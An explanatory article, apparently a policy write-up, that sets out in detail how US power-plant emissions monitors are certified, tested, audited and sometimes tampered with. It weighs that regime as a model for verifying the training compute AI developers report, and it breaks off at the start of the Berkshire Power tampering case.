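# Smokestack emissions monitoring as a model for verifying AI training compute

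## What is stack emissions monitoring, and why compare it with AI compute reporting?

Stack emissions monitoring measures the gases that leave the chimney, or stack, of a power plant or factory. Large coal-fired plants in the United States use a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), which samples, analyses and records the gases hour by hour. The plant's owner buys and runs this equipment and reports the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For every ton of sulphur dioxide reported, the owner must give up a permit it could otherwise sell to another plant.

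AI compute reporting is newer and much less developed. A company that trains a large AI model counts the arithmetic operations used in training and reports the total. Several laws use that total to decide whether the model triggers special duties. *FLOP around and find out*, a 2026 write-up of experiments on estimating such totals from outside, points out that these legal thresholds rely entirely on developers' own reports.

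In both stack emissions monitoring and AI compute reporting, the company that reports the number owns the equipment behind it and benefits when the number is low. US regulators let power plants keep the equipment, but wrote rules about what kind of instrument they must use, how to test it and who may check the results. Whether something similar could work for AI chips is an open question.

### Following a sample of gas

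An extractive system pumps a steady stream of gas from a probe in the stack, along a sample line, to an analyser in a climate-controlled shelter. The gas is wet, and any water that condensed on the way would remove some of the sulphur dioxide. Some plants therefore dry the sample before it reaches the analyser, and a few heat the whole line. Many dilute the gas with a large amount of purified air, which keeps it above its dew point, according to EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009). In-situ monitors need no sample line because they measure the gas inside the stack, and some models do this by sending a beam of light across the stack to a detector.

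The analyser measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas, in parts per million, and must complete a measurement cycle at least once every 15 minutes. A computer called the data acquisition and handling system averages the readings over each hour. An hour normally counts as measured only if each of its four quarters contains a valid reading.

Part 60 of the federal air regulations, in the eCFR (the government's online edition), defines a continuous monitoring system as all the equipment that samples, conditions and analyses the gas and provides a permanent record. By that standard, a counter on an AI chip would be an incomplete monitoring system without a reliable log.

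A concentration is still not an amount. If a plant blew an equal volume of clean air into its stack, the analyser's reading would fall by half while exactly as much sulphur dioxide went into the sky. The system therefore needs a second instrument, which measures how much gas passes up the stack in an hour. The calculation is then

mass per hour = concentration × stack gas flow × a conversion constant,

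sometimes with a correction for moisture. Suppose 60 million cubic feet of gas pass up the stack in an hour at 500 parts per million. That makes 30,000 cubic feet of sulphur dioxide. A cubic foot of it weighs about a sixth of a pound, so the hour comes to roughly 5,000 pounds, or two and a half US tons. The extra air no longer helps the plant, since it halves one factor and doubles the other. But an error in either instrument passes straight into the result: a flow monitor that reads 5% low makes the tonnage 5% low, however good the gas analyser is.

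### Why every ton had to be counted

Ordinary pollution limits apply to a rate, such as pounds of pollutant per unit of fuel burned. A plant can meet such a limit and still emit more in total by running longer. In November 1990 the US Congress set up the Acid Rain Program, which limits total emissions instead. EPA caps the tons of sulphur dioxide that power plants can emit each year and divides the cap into allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Plants can buy and sell allowances, but at the end of the year each must hold enough to cover its emissions.

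An occasional stack test may be enough to enforce a limit on a plant's emission rate, but it is a poor measure of the yearly total, because the coal changes, the load varies, and pollution controls break. EPA gives this as the reason for continuous monitoring, because allowances represent the mass emitted over a whole period and measurement therefore has to cover all of it, including start-ups and malfunctions.

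Allowance trading is another reason monitors must be accurate. Suppose a plant with 1,000 allowances emits 1,000 tons, but its monitor shows 900. It can sell the 100 allowances it appears not to need, and the buyer can use them to emit 100 more tons. National emissions are then 100 tons over the cap, even though every account balances. Because an inaccurate monitor at one plant undermines the allowances held by others, EPA insists that a ton from any source must equal a ton from any other.

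In the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress requires the owner and operator of every source in the program to install a CEMS on each affected unit (roughly, each boiler or turbine) and assure the quality of its data, including volumetric flow as well as pollutants. The penalty for each ton emitted without an allowance started at $2,000 and rises with inflation. The owner must also make up the excess tonnage, normally in the following year. If data are missing and the owner cannot supply a satisfactory substitute, EPA must treat the unit as if it had been running without emission controls.

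EPA published the detailed rule, Part 75, in January 1993. It covers units that burn fossil fuel and serve a generator of more than 25 megawatts, though some smaller new units have to apply for an exemption. According to eCFR's *Title 40*, the first group of plants had only until 15 November 1993 to install their monitoring systems and finish the certification tests, and most of the rest had until 1 January 1995.

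Oil- and gas-fired units may instead monitor sulphur dioxide by metering their fuel and analysing its sulphur content, since the sulphur in the fuel leaves the boiler as sulphur dioxide. So the regime accepts measurement of an input, provided the input determines the output closely enough.

### What training compute is

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Most of these operations come from multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, so the count can be calculated from the matrices' sizes. Multiplying an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix takes about 2mkn FLOP, half of them multiplications and half additions. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows each, that is about 137 billion FLOP,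 and a training run involves a great many such multiplications. The largest models' totals were approaching 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2026.

FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a rate. Outsiders calculate the amount from the rate much as a power plant calculates tons from flow. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the duration of the run, and the share of top speed the chips actually achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP/s, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30%, the total is 2.3 × 10^25. Outsiders have to guess this percentage because they have no equivalent of the plant's flow monitor.

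*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that legislators attach duties to this number because more compute generally makes a model more capable, and more capable models could do more harm. The article describes a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, not an end in itself.

The unit for AI compute is less settled than the ton is for emissions. Chips often repeat calculations during training, because redoing a step can take less memory than storing its result. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator might honestly declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25, so a perfect meter on the chips would read 50% higher than the declaration. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has noted that compute, unlike money, energy and carbon emissions, has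 no generally accepted accounting standard. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) discussed standardised accounting, with a possible role for auditors, but did not go as far as recommending comprehensive reporting for everyone.

AI compute is easier to verify in one respect, because a regulator only needs to know whether a model's training compute is above or below a threshold. A power plant must surrender an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so every ton matters. If a training run used three times the threshold, a meter that reads 40% low would still show 1.8 times the threshold. High accuracy is most useful near the threshold, where a developer also has the most to gain from underreporting.

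### Has anyone proposed this?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to adapt stack monitoring to AI compute, so the comparison has no established defenders or critics.

The most similar proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), borrows the Acid Rain Program's tradable allowances rather than its emissions monitoring. The allowances would cover the power that companies use to run finished models for users. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they think a cap there would harm research. A company's allocation would be its output in FLOP, times a benchmark for watts per FLOP, times an adjustment factor. In their simplified model, a company that can trade uses fewer FLOP than one that cannot, because it can sell the allowances it saves.

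Bornstein and Bedi remark that "one cannot incentivize what one cannot measure", but they describe no monitors, calibration or inspection for their scheme. This gap matters more than usual because the allocation grows with the FLOP a company reports. A company would therefore profit from overstating its FLOP, and nothing in the scheme would catch it. The Acid Rain Program, by contrast, had its allowances and its monitoring requirement in the same statute.

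Writers on AI verification mostly use models other than smokestack monitoring. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cites airlines that check passenger lists and banks that check identities, but these check who somebody is rather than measure a quantity. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a 2026 post, is closer, since it is about measurement. Its models are the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and a volunteer network that tracks navigation satellites. Smokestack monitoring is a better match than the bank and airline checks because it involves a company measuring a running total on its own premises, with its own instrument, for a regulator who has reason to doubt the result.

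### Four parts to test

Smokestack monitoring relies on a certified instrument, calibration against an independent reference, protection against tampering, and outside inspection. These are worth assessing separately, because AI chips might do well on one and badly on another.

At a power plant, the certified instrument is the continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS). It normally has to pass a set of tests before its data count as valid, and regulators then have 120 days to review the owner's application and can still reject it. Several instruments could fill this role for AI. Chips already report telemetry, which is data about their own operation, such as power draw and memory traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how future chips could issue signed measurements of the computation in a training run. A power meter outside the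 chip could also be used, much like the fuel meter on a gas-fired unit, but energy use does not determine the number of operations the way the sulphur in fuel determines the amount of sulphur dioxide.

Calibration needs a second way of measuring the same thing. For a stack, a crew uses its own equipment to measure the same gas by an official method and compares the results. EPA's *Part 75 Policy and Technical Resources* specifies that a recognised testing body must carry out these accuracy tests. A similar check for compute could start from the rule for counting matrix operations. Someone who knows the sizes of the matrices in a job can calculate its FLOP and compare the result with the meter reading. It is harder to say whether such a test job resembles real training closely enough.

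Tampering looks like the weakest point of the comparison. Chip telemetry comes from software that the operator controls, and *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* concedes that nobody can currently tell a genuine signal from a forged or replayed one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting might also miss deliberate misstatement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions power meters that detect tampering, but notes that they cannot show what computation took place. An AI developer can also rewrite the training job so that a meter that works correctly misreads it. This has no close counterpart at the stack, because a dishonest plant can doctor its monitor but can hardly make sulphur dioxide look like something else.

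EPA receives the hourly record every quarter, checks it electronically and has an audit programme. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting by AI developers cannot replace outside verification of this kind. But developers have a stronger case for secrecy than power plants do, because a detailed log of a training run could reveal how they build their models.

Smokestack inspectors know where the smokestacks are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks: checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator says, and making sure that there are no undeclared uses. All four parts of the stack regime belong to the first task. A flawless meter in one data centre would not detect another data centre that the operator never mentioned.

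## How is a stack monitor certified and kept accurate?

Under Part 75, the owner of a power plant writes a monitoring plan, runs certification tests on the new CEMS, and then repeats most of those tests for as long as the system is in use. If the system fails a test, or the owner misses one, the owner has to report substitute values instead of the system's readings. EPA accepts any type of CEMS that can meet the design specifications and pass the tests, according to its *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers*.

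### The monitoring plan

The monitoring plan lists the plant's instruments and the range of values each has to cover. For sulphur dioxide, the range is based on the maximum potential concentration, which is the highest concentration the plant's dirtiest fuel could produce in the gas with no pollution controls running. Under EPA's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), the owner can calculate this concentration from the highest sulphur content and the lowest heating value in at least 12 months of fuel samples. A lower heating value raises the result because the plant has to burn more fuel for the same output.

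The owner multiplies this concentration by a factor between 1.00 and 1.25 and rounds up to get the span. The span determines how strong the calibration gases must be, and the limit in the daily test is a percentage of it. An inflated span would therefore loosen that limit, and an owner needs EPA's approval to use a span larger than the formula gives.

Suppose a plant's coal could produce 1,800 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur dioxide, but its scrubber, which washes that gas out, normally keeps the level near 200 ppm. An instrument scaled for 1,800 ppm would take almost all its readings in the bottom ninth of its range. EPA wants most readings to fall between 20% and 80% of full scale, so this plant needs a second, lower range. If the operator expects at most 300 ppm while the scrubber is working, it can set the lower span at 300 ppm. For hours when the scrubber fails, the operator must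 either keep a high-range instrument or report twice the maximum potential concentration, here 3,600 ppm, for every hour in which the gas exceeds the lower range.

Placement also affects accuracy, because gas in a stack can swirl or form layers. A probe that samples at a single point should be in the central part of the stack or at least a metre from the wall. A flow monitor should normally be at least eight stack diameters after the last bend or other disturbance and two before the next. In a stack six metres wide, that means at least 48 metres of undisturbed flow below the monitor. Some stacks have no such place, but a monitor in a worse position is acceptable if it passes the accuracy tests. An owner who cannot find a workable position can petition EPA to use another method.

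### Certification

The owner must tell EPA and the state at least 21 days before certification testing starts, according to EPA's *Summary of Part 75 Administrative Processes*, which leaves time to send an observer. eCFR's *Initial certification and recertification procedures* lists five tests for a sulphur dioxide monitor:

- a calibration error test on seven consecutive operating days
- a linearity check
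- a relative accuracy test audit (RATA)
- a bias test, which uses the RATA's results
- a cycle time test

The cycle time test measures how quickly the monitor responds. A technician switches the monitor from stack gas to calibration gas and times how long the reading takes to move 95% of the way to the new value. The limit is 15 minutes. Flow monitors skip the linearity and cycle time tests, but most of them need a RATA at three different loads, because they can be accurate at full load but not at half load.

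The owner must also test the data acquisition and handling system, because an accurate analyser is of little use if the software drops its high readings. The test has to show that the system calculates hourly averages correctly and applies the right corrections and substitute values.

A system that passes is provisionally certified immediately. The owner has 45 days to submit the application, according to EPA's *Initial certification or recertification application* (2023), and EPA then has 120 days to review it. If EPA does not answer in time, a system that meets the performance requirements counts as certified. If EPA rejects the application, the readings since the tests become invalid, and the owner must report the maximum potential concentration and flow for every hour of operation until the system is fixed and passes. The plant with the scrubber would have to report 1,800 ppm instead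 of about 200, so its reported emissions would be at least nine times its real ones.

After certification, the main tests recur on the schedule below, taken from the limits in Appendix A and from EPA's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023).

| Test | How often | Limit for a sulphur dioxide monitor | Limit for a flow monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error test | Every operating day | 5% of span (2.5% at certification) | 6% of span (3% at certification) |
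| Linearity check | Every quarter | 5% of the gas's certified value, or 5 ppm | Not required |
| Flow-to-load comparison | Every quarter | Not required | 10% to 20%, depending on the unit's size and the data used |
| RATA | Every two quarters, or every four if the monitor is accurate enough (usually 7.5% or better) | 10%, or a mean difference of 15 ppm if the stack averages 250 ppm or less | 10%, or a mean difference of 2 feet per second in slow-moving gas |

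Quarters in which the unit ran for fewer than 168 hours generally do not count towards these deadlines. But even a plant that seldom runs can go at most four calendar quarters without a linearity check and eight without a RATA, plus a short grace period.

### Daily and quarterly checks

Every day that the unit runs, the plant feeds two calibration gases into the sulphur dioxide monitor. One has a concentration at or near zero and the other is usually between 80% and 100% of span. The daily error is

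calibration error = |certified value − monitor reading| / span × 100%.

If a monitor with a span of 300 ppm reads 264 ppm on a gas certified at 270 ppm, its error is 6 ppm, or 2% of span. The monitor fails the daily test if the error exceeds 5% of span, which is 15 ppm here. The limit is a percentage of the span, not of the reading, so 15 ppm would be a 7.5% error at this plant's usual 200 ppm.

The calibration gas must pass through the filters, the other conditioning equipment and as much of the probe as is practical, so the test can reveal a leak or a contaminated sample line as well as a faulty analyser. For monitors that shine a beam across the stack, the technician can place a cell of calibration gas in the beam's path.

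After a successful test, the plant may adjust the monitor back towards the certified values. The plant has to record either the reading before the adjustment or the size of the adjustment, so the drift remains visible in the log. A pass validates the monitor's data for the next 26 hours, which is a day plus two hours' grace. If the plant has not run another test by then, the data become invalid from the following hour, even if nothing is wrong with the monitor.

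Flow monitors have a weaker daily test than gas monitors because flow has no equivalent of a cylinder of certified gas. The plant applies a known signal, such as a pressure pulse, and checks whether the monitor converts it into the right number. The plant may apply the signal at the transducer, the part that converts pressure or sound into an electrical signal, so the test can skip the probe. A separate daily check looks for blocked lines and faulty sensors. Neither test shows whether the gas passing the probe is typical of the whole stack.

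The quarterly flow-to-load comparison partly fills this gap by using the unit's electrical output, which the plant has its own reasons to meter carefully. Suppose the last RATA found 60 million cubic feet of gas per hour at 300 megawatts, or 200,000 cubic feet per megawatt. If the hourly ratios in the next quarter stay near 165,000, they are about 17.5% below the RATA ratio. The limit for a unit of this size is 15% with unadjusted flow data, so the owner has to investigate the monitor or run a new RATA. The owner may first exclude unrepresentative hours, such as those when the unit burned a different fuel or changed load quickly.

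The sulphur dioxide monitor undergoes a linearity check every quarter. The daily test uses only two gases, so a monitor could be right at both ends of its scale and wrong in the middle, where most stack readings fall. The linearity check uses three gases, at 20–30%, 50–60% and 80–100% of the monitor's span. The tester injects each gas three times, never using the same one twice in a row. The average reading for each gas must be within 5% of its certified value, or within 5 ppm. For a 165 ppm gas, that allows an error of about 8 ppm.

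Nobody may adjust the monitor during a linearity check, apart from the routine daily correction, but the owner may adjust it beforehand and run trial injections of the gases. These trials do not have to be reported if the readings come within 5% or 5 ppm of the certified values. Because the check shows how the monitor performs after a tune-up, the daily log is better evidence of how it normally performs.

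### Where the calibration gas gets its value

All these gas tests depend on the concentration printed on the cylinder. In the United States, that number traces back through a chain of comparisons to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement laboratory. A plant may use reference gases of certified composition sold by NIST, or buy a commercial mixture called EPA Protocol gas. The producer measures this mixture against standards traceable to NIST, following a published EPA procedure, and certifies the result. The uncertainty may be no more than 2% of the stated value, at 95% confidence, so a cylinder labelled 270 ppm should contain between about 265 and 275 ppm.

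Producers certify their own Protocol gas, and a plant can't easily tell if a label is wrong. EPA's *Protocol Gas Verification Program* addresses this problem. Plants under Part 75 must buy their Protocol gas from a production site that takes part in the program. EPA has sample cylinders from these sites analysed and publishes the results, so a supplier with inaccurate labels risks losing customers. EPA's *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) amended the program's rules, with the stated aim of making emissions data more accurate.

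A plant has its own reason to buy Protocol gas from a site in the program, because it generally cannot use a test run with gas from any other site to validate its data, however well the monitor performed. The main exception is when an independent laboratory analyses the cylinder and confirms that it meets the 2% requirement. EPA applies this rule to daily tests, linearity checks and RATAs.

### The relative accuracy test audit

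A monitor can measure calibration gas from a cylinder perfectly and still misreport the stack's emissions, for example because its probe sits in a layer of unusually clean gas. The relative accuracy test audit (RATA) therefore compares the monitor's readings of real stack gas with measurements that a qualified crew takes at the same time using the reference method. During the test, the plant burns its normal fuel and, if the monitor measures sulphur dioxide, runs at its normal load.

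To measure sulphur dioxide, the crew can use Method 6, a wet-chemical analysis, or Method 6C, which uses a portable analyser. It usually samples at several points across the stack. To measure flow, it uses Method 2, which involves measuring the speed of the gas at a series of points. Each run lasts at least 21 minutes for gas and at least five minutes for flow. The crew must do at least nine runs. It can do more and reject up to three, as long as nine remain, but it must also report the rejected runs.

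The reference method is not fully independent of the plant's monitor. With Method 6C, the test crew also calibrates its analyser with a gas cylinder, often the same kind of Protocol gas that the plant uses. If both bought from a supplier whose labels were all 3% too high, both instruments would be wrong by the same amount. They would agree closely in the RATA, and only a check of the gas itself could find the error.

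For each run, the tester subtracts the monitor's value from the reference value. The calculation then needs four numbers: the mean of these differences, their standard deviation S, the number of runs n, and a value t from a statistical table, which depends on n. They give the confidence coefficient, a margin of error for the mean difference:

cc = t × S / √n

Relative accuracy is the mean difference plus this margin, as a share of the reference mean:

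relative accuracy = (|mean difference| + |cc|) / reference mean × 100%

Despite its name, relative accuracy measures error, so a lower figure is better.

Suppose the crew does nine runs on the plant with the scrubber. The reference method averages 200 ppm and the monitor averages 192, so the mean difference is 8. The standard deviation of the differences is 6, and t for nine runs is 2.306. Then

cc = 2.306 × 6 / √9 = 4.6

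relative accuracy = (8 + 4.6) / 200 = 6.3%.

The monitor passes because the result is below the 10% limit. The result is also below 7.5%, so the next RATA is due after four operating quarters instead of two, and an owner with an accurate monitor pays for half as many audits.

### Correcting a monitor that reads low

A monitor that passes the RATA may still read low, which means its owner needs fewer allowances. EPA therefore applies a separate bias test to the RATA's results. The monitor fails if the reference mean exceeds the monitor's mean by more than the confidence coefficient, because a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

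In the example, the difference of 8 is larger than 4.6, so the monitor fails the bias test. It stays in service, but the owner has to multiply its later readings by a bias adjustment factor:

bias adjustment factor = 1 + mean difference / monitor mean = 1 + 8/192 = 1.042.

The plant now reports 200 ppm for an hour in which the monitor records 192. If the plant's unadjusted emissions for the following year were 10,000 tons, the correction would add about 420 tons, and the owner would need that many more allowances. Flow monitors have their own factor, which is multiplied by this one, so a flow factor of 1.03 would bring the total increase in reported tonnage to about 7.3%.

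The correction can only raise reported emissions, because EPA allows no factor below 1.000. If the monitor had averaged 208 ppm against the same reference mean, it would have passed the bias test, and the owner would have kept reporting 4% too much. The owner would have to repair the monitor to avoid giving up allowances for emissions that did not occur.

More scatter in the readings makes the bias test easier to pass but worsens relative accuracy. If the standard deviation in the example were 12 instead of 6, the confidence coefficient would double to 9.2, and the monitor would pass the bias test and avoid correction despite the same 8 ppm shortfall. Its relative accuracy, however, would be 8.6%. On a dirtier stack, a result above 7.5% would mean two audits a year instead of one. This plant would keep its yearly audits, because a stack that averages 250 ppm or less also qualifies if the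 monitor's mean is within 12 ppm of the reference mean. A low reading goes uncorrected only if the mean difference is no larger than the confidence coefficient, and under the ordinary limit the two together may not exceed 10% of the reference mean. The largest shortfall that can pass a RATA uncorrected under that limit is therefore 5% of the reference mean.

The rule is looser for cleaner stacks, where sulphur dioxide averages 250 ppm or less. Their monitors can pass with a mean difference of up to 15 ppm, whatever percentage that is, and the owner may use a default factor of 1.111 instead of the calculated one. For example, if the reference mean is 50 ppm and the monitor reads 36, the monitor passes because the difference is 14. The calculated factor would be 1.389, but the owner can use 1.111 and report 40 ppm, which is still 20% too low. The loss in tons is small because such stacks emit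 little, but the exception deserves some caution as a model for other kinds of measurement.

The owner may also repeat the RATA as often as necessary to get a better factor or a longer interval between audits. This encourages repairs, but it also means that an owner could, in principle, keep testing until chance produced a good result. Each attempt requires another round of testing, though, and the owner has to report completed attempts to EPA, including failures. EPA can also subject a unit to a RATA at any time.

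### What happens after a failure or a change

When a monitor fails a daily test, a linearity check or a RATA, EPA calls it "out-of-control". Its data are invalid from the hour of the failure until the hour it passes the test again.

Failing one of these routine tests normally invalidates only later readings. If a monitor fails its RATA in June, its readings from May usually stand, although it may have been just as wrong then. The bias adjustment factor likewise applies only from the hour after the RATA. The daily test limits the damage from ordinary drift because it would reveal a large error on calibration gas within about a day. But an error that calibration gas cannot reveal, such as a flow probe that no longer measures typical gas, could last much longer. The flow-to-load comparison might catch it if it is big enough. Otherwise it could persist until the next RATA, which may be up to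 a year away at a plant that runs continuously.

The owner must recertify a monitoring system after any change that may significantly affect its ability to measure accurately, such as replacing the analyser or moving the probe. The same applies to changes to the plant that may significantly alter the flow or concentration of gas in the stack. The owner then has to repeat all the certification tests that apply, unless EPA agrees to fewer. Smaller changes require only the relevant test. For instance, an owner who changes the coefficients that convert a flow monitor's signal into a flow rate has to run a RATA at three loads and keep a record of the new coefficients for inspectors.

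Recertification can take weeks, and a plant would lose a lot of data if none of it counted in the meantime, so the eCFR lets data count provisionally. Once the work is finished, the monitor takes a calibration error test, and if it passes, its data become "conditionally valid". The owner then has 168 operating hours to complete the linearity check and 720 to complete the RATA. If the monitor passes everything on time, the conditional data become fully valid. If it fails the linearity check or the RATA, the data normally become invalid back to the start of the test period, which gives the owner a reason to be sure of the repair before starting that period.

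### Hours without valid data

If missing hours counted as zero emissions, an owner could lower its reported emissions by letting the monitor fail. EPA's *General provisions* therefore require the owner to fill in a substitute value for each hour in which the unit burned fuel but the monitor recorded no valid data. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allows the owner to avoid this missing-data substitution by using a certified backup monitor or taking measurements by a reference method.

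The value depends on the length of the gap and the monitor's data availability, which is the share of the unit's past operating hours for which the monitor produced valid data. The table follows the sulphur dioxide tiers in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. Its last column applies them to a 48-hour gap at the plant with the scrubber, which actually emits 200 ppm, or about 48 tons over the two days. The example assumes that the flow monitor still works and that the previous 720 valid hourly readings had a 90th percentile of 240 ppm, a 95th percentile of 260 ppm and a maximum of 290 ppm.

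| Data availability | Shorter gap | Longer gap | Reported for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 90th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours | 58 tons |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 95th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours | 62 tons |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the previous 720 valid hours | Same | 70 tons |
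| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Same | 432 tons |

For longer gaps in the two upper tiers, the owner has to use the average of the hours on either side if it is above the percentile. Only a tenth of recent hours exceeded the 90th percentile, so a plant with steady emissions loses little in the top tier. In the bottom tier, the same two-day gap requires 384 more allowances than the plant's true emissions would.

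In the lowest tier, a plant that can show its scrubber was operating properly throughout the gap may report a lower value. This is the greater of the highest concentration it expects with the scrubber on and 1.25 times the highest reading with the scrubber on in the previous 720 valid hours. In the example, that value is about 363 ppm, which reduces the total for the 48 hours from 432 tons to 87. This gives the owner a strong reason to keep good records of the scrubber as well as the monitor.

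The same tiers apply to missing flow data, but with a longer look-back of 2,160 valid hours. The substitute value comes from hours when the unit ran at a similar load, because flow rises and falls with output. For a short gap in the top two tiers, it is the average flow at that load.

The tiers give owners good reasons to repair a monitor quickly and to keep a spare, but they do much less to deter short gaps. If the scrubber fails for ten hours and the gas climbs to 1,800 ppm, the plant emits about 90 tons. If the monitor is off for exactly those ten hours, and its availability is above 95%, averaging the hours before and after gives 200 ppm, or 10 tons. The owner would appear to have saved 80 allowances. Appendix B therefore requires owners to record the scrubber's own operating data during every such gap, so a dishonest owner would have to falsify that data too. Owners also can't repeat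 the method often, because every lost hour lowers the monitor's availability. Over a year of continuous running, 95% availability allows 438 missing hours, or about 18 days.

### The European approach

European plants follow the standard EN 14181, which sets three quality assurance levels (QALs) and an annual test. In QAL1, or type approval, the manufacturer has an instrument model tested in the laboratory and in the field to show that it can be accurate enough for the job. Part 75 has no such stage, so an American owner can install any model that then passes Part 75's tests on the stack.

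QAL2 takes place at the plant, where a test laboratory makes at least 15 measurements with a reference method alongside the installed instrument. The laboratory uses them to derive a calibration function, the formula that converts the instrument's signal into a concentration. Unlike the American bias adjustment, the European function can lower reported values as well as raise them. Under QAL3, the operator regularly checks the instrument's zero and span readings and plots them on a control chart, which helps separate real drift from random variation. An annual surveillance test repeats the comparison with at least five reference measurements to check whether the calibration function is still valid.

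The two systems also treat measurement uncertainty differently. Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, operators of large combustion plants subtract a margin for uncertainty from their hourly readings before comparing them with the emission limit. This favors the operator, which makes some sense when checking whether a plant has broken a limit. Under Part 75, plants count tons against tradable allowances, so any ton left out lets someone else emit another. A rule on training compute would have to specify how to treat uncertainty in readings close to its threshold.

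The directive also handles missing hours differently from Part 75. It discards any day with more than three invalid hourly averages, and if a plant loses more than ten days in a year, the authority must require the operator to make the monitoring more reliable. A plant that has to meet a concentration limit can leave out a few bad days because the remaining days can still be checked against the limit. A plant under Part 75 cannot drop hours, because its allowances have to cover the whole year's tonnage.

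## Has stack monitoring produced honest numbers?

The tests in Part 75 show whether a monitor can measure correctly, but not whether the owner tampered with it between tests or whether the plant's software reported what the monitor measured. To find these problems, EPA has to examine the submitted data and the plants.

### How EPA checks the data

Plants submit their data through EPA software that runs thousands of electronic checks. According to EPA's *Part 75 CEMS Desk Audit Guide* (2022), the checks catch arithmetic errors, missing test results and contradictions, such as a unit that has a CEMS but whose report uses a different monitoring method. The plant receives a feedback report with each submission.

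After each quarter, EPA staff run further checks to find data that satisfy the rules but look odd. If a monitor reports exactly the same value for a long time, it may be stuck. If carbon dioxide readings fall steadily, outside air may be leaking into the sampling system, which would dilute the sulphur dioxide as well. EPA analysts then work with the plant to find the cause, and the plant resubmits its data if necessary.

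EPA staff sometimes also compare the emissions data with what plants report to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. For example, a plant that burned more coal but reported less sulphur dioxide should be able to show that it used cleaner coal or a better scrubber. An owner who falsified the emissions data would have to make them fit the figures that the plant had given the other agency for a different purpose.

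Finally, EPA audits some plants, either on site or remotely. It chooses some of them based on the software's feedback reports, the quarterly checks or other analyses, and others at random. Without random selection, EPA might never audit a plant whose false data looked ordinary.

A desk audit takes 12 to 16 weeks, and the auditor works by email and video call. The plant sends its latest RATA report, the certificates for its calibration gases, sample pages from the maintenance logbook and the minute-by-minute data from its last linearity check. It also sends photographs of the number engraved on a gas cylinder and the number entered in the data system, so the auditor can see whether they match. The auditor's standard questions include whether the plant corrects its data between measurement and reporting, and whether anyone has changed the flow monitor's coefficients since the last three-load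 RATA, because a small change in either place could lower every reading. But the plant knows about the audit in advance, takes the photographs itself and chooses the logbook pages, so a desk audit is probably better at finding mistakes than deceit.

*EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019), a report by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, examined records from 77 randomly chosen units. It found that the automated screening worked as intended and that the few inaccuracies did not affect whether the data met the quality requirements. However, the review compared the plants' reports with their own supporting records, and the office concluded that only on-site audits could fully establish that the data were valid.

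Between the start of 2016 and June 2018, EPA carried out field audits at only 16 of more than 1,000 facilities. At that pace, visiting every facility once would take over 150 years. Nine of the ten state agencies that the watchdog contacted were doing no field audits. EPA agreed to develop a shorter audit that state and local inspectors could add to their other visits.

### The American record

EPA has calculated how often the monitors produced valid data (EPA 2021), counted the hours that plants had to fill with substitute values (EPA 2021), and collected the results of relative accuracy test audits, or RATAs (EPA 2022).

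| Measurement | Median availability, 2020 | Hours with substitute values, 2015–2019 | Median relative accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide concentration | 99.8% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Stack gas flow | 99.9% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration | 99.7% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The typical monitor is well inside the 10% limit for relative accuracy. The median for sulphur dioxide was 3.0% in 2017 and slightly worse in 2021. These medians leave out monitors that passed under the looser rule for cleaner stacks. EPA's *Monitoring Insights* notes that plants have used that rule more often over the years, and that the differences those plants reported were well below what the rule allows.

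The penalties for missing data apply in practice. Across all the measurements in EPA's analysis, plants substituted values for only 0.6% of 181 million operating hours. But for about 42% of those substituted hours, they had to use the rules most likely to overstate emissions.

The best instruments, CEMS, are installed where most of the pollution is. In 2023, only 16.4% of the units in a related sulphur dioxide program for eastern states used CEMS to measure the gas, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024). They included every coal-fired unit, and CEMS measured 99% of the program's sulphur dioxide emissions. A regulator of AI compute might likewise need its most expensive meters at only a small share of data centres, if most large training runs take place in a few of them.

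Plants have complied almost completely with the allowance requirement since the Acid Rain Program began. This is weak evidence that their data are honest, because EPA calculates how many allowances a plant owes from the plant's own monitor. The availability and accuracy figures are also weak evidence, because a rigged monitor can run 99.8% of the time and a RATA shows how a monitor performed on a day the owner knew about in advance.

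### Berkshire Power

Berkshire Power Plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, is a 252-megawatt gas-fired plant, according to Power Magazine's *Air Emissions Tampering Leads to Felony Charges at Power Plant*. One company owned it, a second managed it, and a third, Wood Group, supplied the staff who ran it. Between 2009 and 2011, the owner and the management company had Wood Group's employees bias the plant's CEMS to show lower emissions than the plant was producing. The companies then reported the false readings to EPA and the state.

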